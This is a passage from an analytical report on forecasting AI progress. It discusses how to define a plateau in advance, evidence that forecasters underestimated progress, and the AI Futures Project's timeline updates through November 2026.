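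Forecasts of dates can move even more. Suppose the company would hand claims over to models once their failure rate fell to 5%. Under her old weights, models had a 60% chance of reaching that rate within two years. Under the new ones, they have a 15% chance within two years and only 35% within four. She no longer has a median date, because she now thinks it more likely than not that models will never reach 5% on these paths. In practice she would add some chance of a later breakthrough, which would put the median far in the future. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project describes a milder version of this effect, saying that if its timelines lengthen, it may also become less certain because the probability spreads over more years.

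The same evidence can also give reasons to lower the chance of automation by an early date and raise it for a later one. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because 2025 hadn't brought the unusually fast progress that such an early date would probably require. It found a reasonable case for raising the chance for 2033, since METR's fast trend had become easier to trust, but judged the reasons for lowering it stronger. In this report's terms, acceleration became less likely and a continued trend somewhat more likely.

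An average of several paths is a poor basis for planning. The 14% in the last row isn't close to the result of any path. The insurer would do better to train some assessors now and decide on the rest in a year. thezvi makes the same point about much larger stakes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, arguing that a plan is bad if it only works if superintelligence arrives after 2027, or only if it arrives that year.

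Expert opinion has a similar spread. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A forecaster who adopts one expert's view therefore leaves out about half of that variation, even if the expert has stated their own uncertainty carefully.

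### Deciding in advance what would count as a plateau

A forecaster can always explain a flat curve by a flaw in the measure, and many such explanations have turned out to be right. But if she blames the measure every time, no evidence could convince her that progress has plateaued.

Probability theory doesn't allow this, because if a new record would have made a plateau less likely, its absence has to make one more likely. Using only the harder test and her starting estimate of 15%, a record within nine months would have lowered the probability of a plateau to 4%, and no record raises it to 41%. She gave a record a 71% chance, and the average of the two revised estimates, weighted by their chances, is the 15% she started with. Someone who would lower the estimate to 4% after a record but keep it at 15% without one can only become more confident in progress.

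The best protection is to write the criteria down before the results arrive. For a forecast made in November 2026, they might look like this:

| Measure | Latest value | If the trend continues to 1 December 2027 | Counts as flat on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 200 claims files | 39 | about 20 | 34 or more |
| Record on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | about 188 | 177 or lower |
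| METR's 50% horizon | about 40 hours | about 700 hours | under 80 hours |

If all three are flat, she will say AI has plateaued and advise the company to train assessors as usual. If only the claims files are flat, she will call it a plateau in this kind of work, which is enough for the company's decision. She also promises to check again a year later, since a plateau is a lasting fall.

The threshold of 34 failures would miss a real plateau about one time in eight and mistake a halved pace for a plateau about one time in seven. A threshold of 38 would give fewer false alarms but miss more plateaus. The better choice depends on whether the company would lose more from training too many assessors or too few, which is easier to judge honestly before seeing the count.

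She should also limit the excuses she accepts for apparent stagnation. If every model fails on a file, two assessors review the file without seeing the models' answers, and the failure counts unless they find a fault in the file. She accepts the claim that companies have something better only if a company has confirmed that a stronger model exists, and only for six months. If METR can no longer measure the best models, she drops that row and doesn't count it for either side.

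Survey questions need the same care. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a question that asked experts to choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The question had no "none of these" option, so experts who expected less progress than the slow scenario couldn't say so.

### Forecasters have mostly been too slow

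The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies expert predictions, has the best records for checking whether people overestimate or underestimate AI. It surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so more than experts. The scores that models reached on three tests by June 2025 were modest surprises, since experts had given them chances of 21%, 25% and 44%, according to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). The gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad was a bigger surprise. Experts had given it an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

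The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel made the same kind of error. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

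The same experts put even odds on an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so getting there in mid-2030 would mean one doubling every three years. That is an extreme slowdown from a pace of one every four months or so. Superforecasters said 2028, which still implies a large slowdown. Some panellists may expect one, but the errors on shorter forecasts suggest that many don't extrapolate exponential trends.

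Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they predicted something within six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months. His own "continuation of trend" figures, published in March 2025, were also too low.

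These errors deserve some weight, and a forecaster who shares the experts' instincts should probably move her estimates towards faster progress. But the errors aren't independent, because one stretch of rapid improvement caused nearly all of them, so they offer only a few separate lessons about how people forecast AI. The forecasts were also about tests with clear scores. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of success on real work, where Naam's figures suggest that the optimists were wrong.

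### Dates that moved later while scores rose

On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 to about 2033 during 2025, although models kept setting records on tests. Over recent years as a whole, however, forecasts have moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* found this shift among all five types of expert it reviewed, though none of them seemed especially reliable.

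Forecasters may move a date back even though progress continues, either because it was slower than they had expected or because the goal looks further away. Suppose the insurer's forecaster had expected the failure rate on claims to halve every year, from 20% to 5% in two years. After one year it is 14% instead of 10%. The models have improved, but if the failure rate keeps falling by 30% a year, it will take three more years to reach 5%, so the date moves back by two years.

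The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. Kokotajlo says in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* that by the time they published it in April 2025, the group already expected things to take longer. AI 2027 was therefore one path among several rather than the group's central forecast.

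| Date of update | What changed |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for it moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates become slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All of the authors expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 |

In early 2026, the project graded its own scenario and found that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. One of the graders later wrote in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that company valuations, which had grown at 44% of the predicted pace, were about on trend again, and that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than before. A forecaster who had treated the grades as proof of a lasting slowdown would have had to change her mind within months.

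In December 2025, AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, partly because it had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before coding was fully automated, as its *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that delay. Later, but still less than a year after the delay, evidence of that kind of speed-up became the main reason for moving the dates earlier again.

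### The November 2026 update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it and lose all of its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts for a similar but not identical milestone was 2050.

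The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the group infers that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

Such a surprise should lower confidence in the model, but it is also a reason to check the observation. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is only about 1.2. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

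Lifland and colleagues estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the extra speed-up that comes with each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
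| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

All of these dates fall within a year and a half, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so an error in those figures would move several dates in the same direction. Treating the dates as independent would repeat the mistake of counting the quiet test and the unchanged claims separately, except that here it would exaggerate acceleration. The first date is also fragile, because the model predicted a later one when the group required it to match a much smaller speed-up in May 2026 as well.

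Thezvi agrees with the direction of the update but thinks some people are overreacting, and puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. That seems a better response to one heavily redacted report, because it gives acceleration much more weight than before without treating it as the only possible path.

The forecast is easy to check because 2027 is close, but its weak point is the condition that nobody deliberately slows development. If 2027 ends without such a system, the forecast's supporters could blame any delayed release or safety review. They should therefore say now how long a delay, and at how many companies, would count as a deliberate slowdown.
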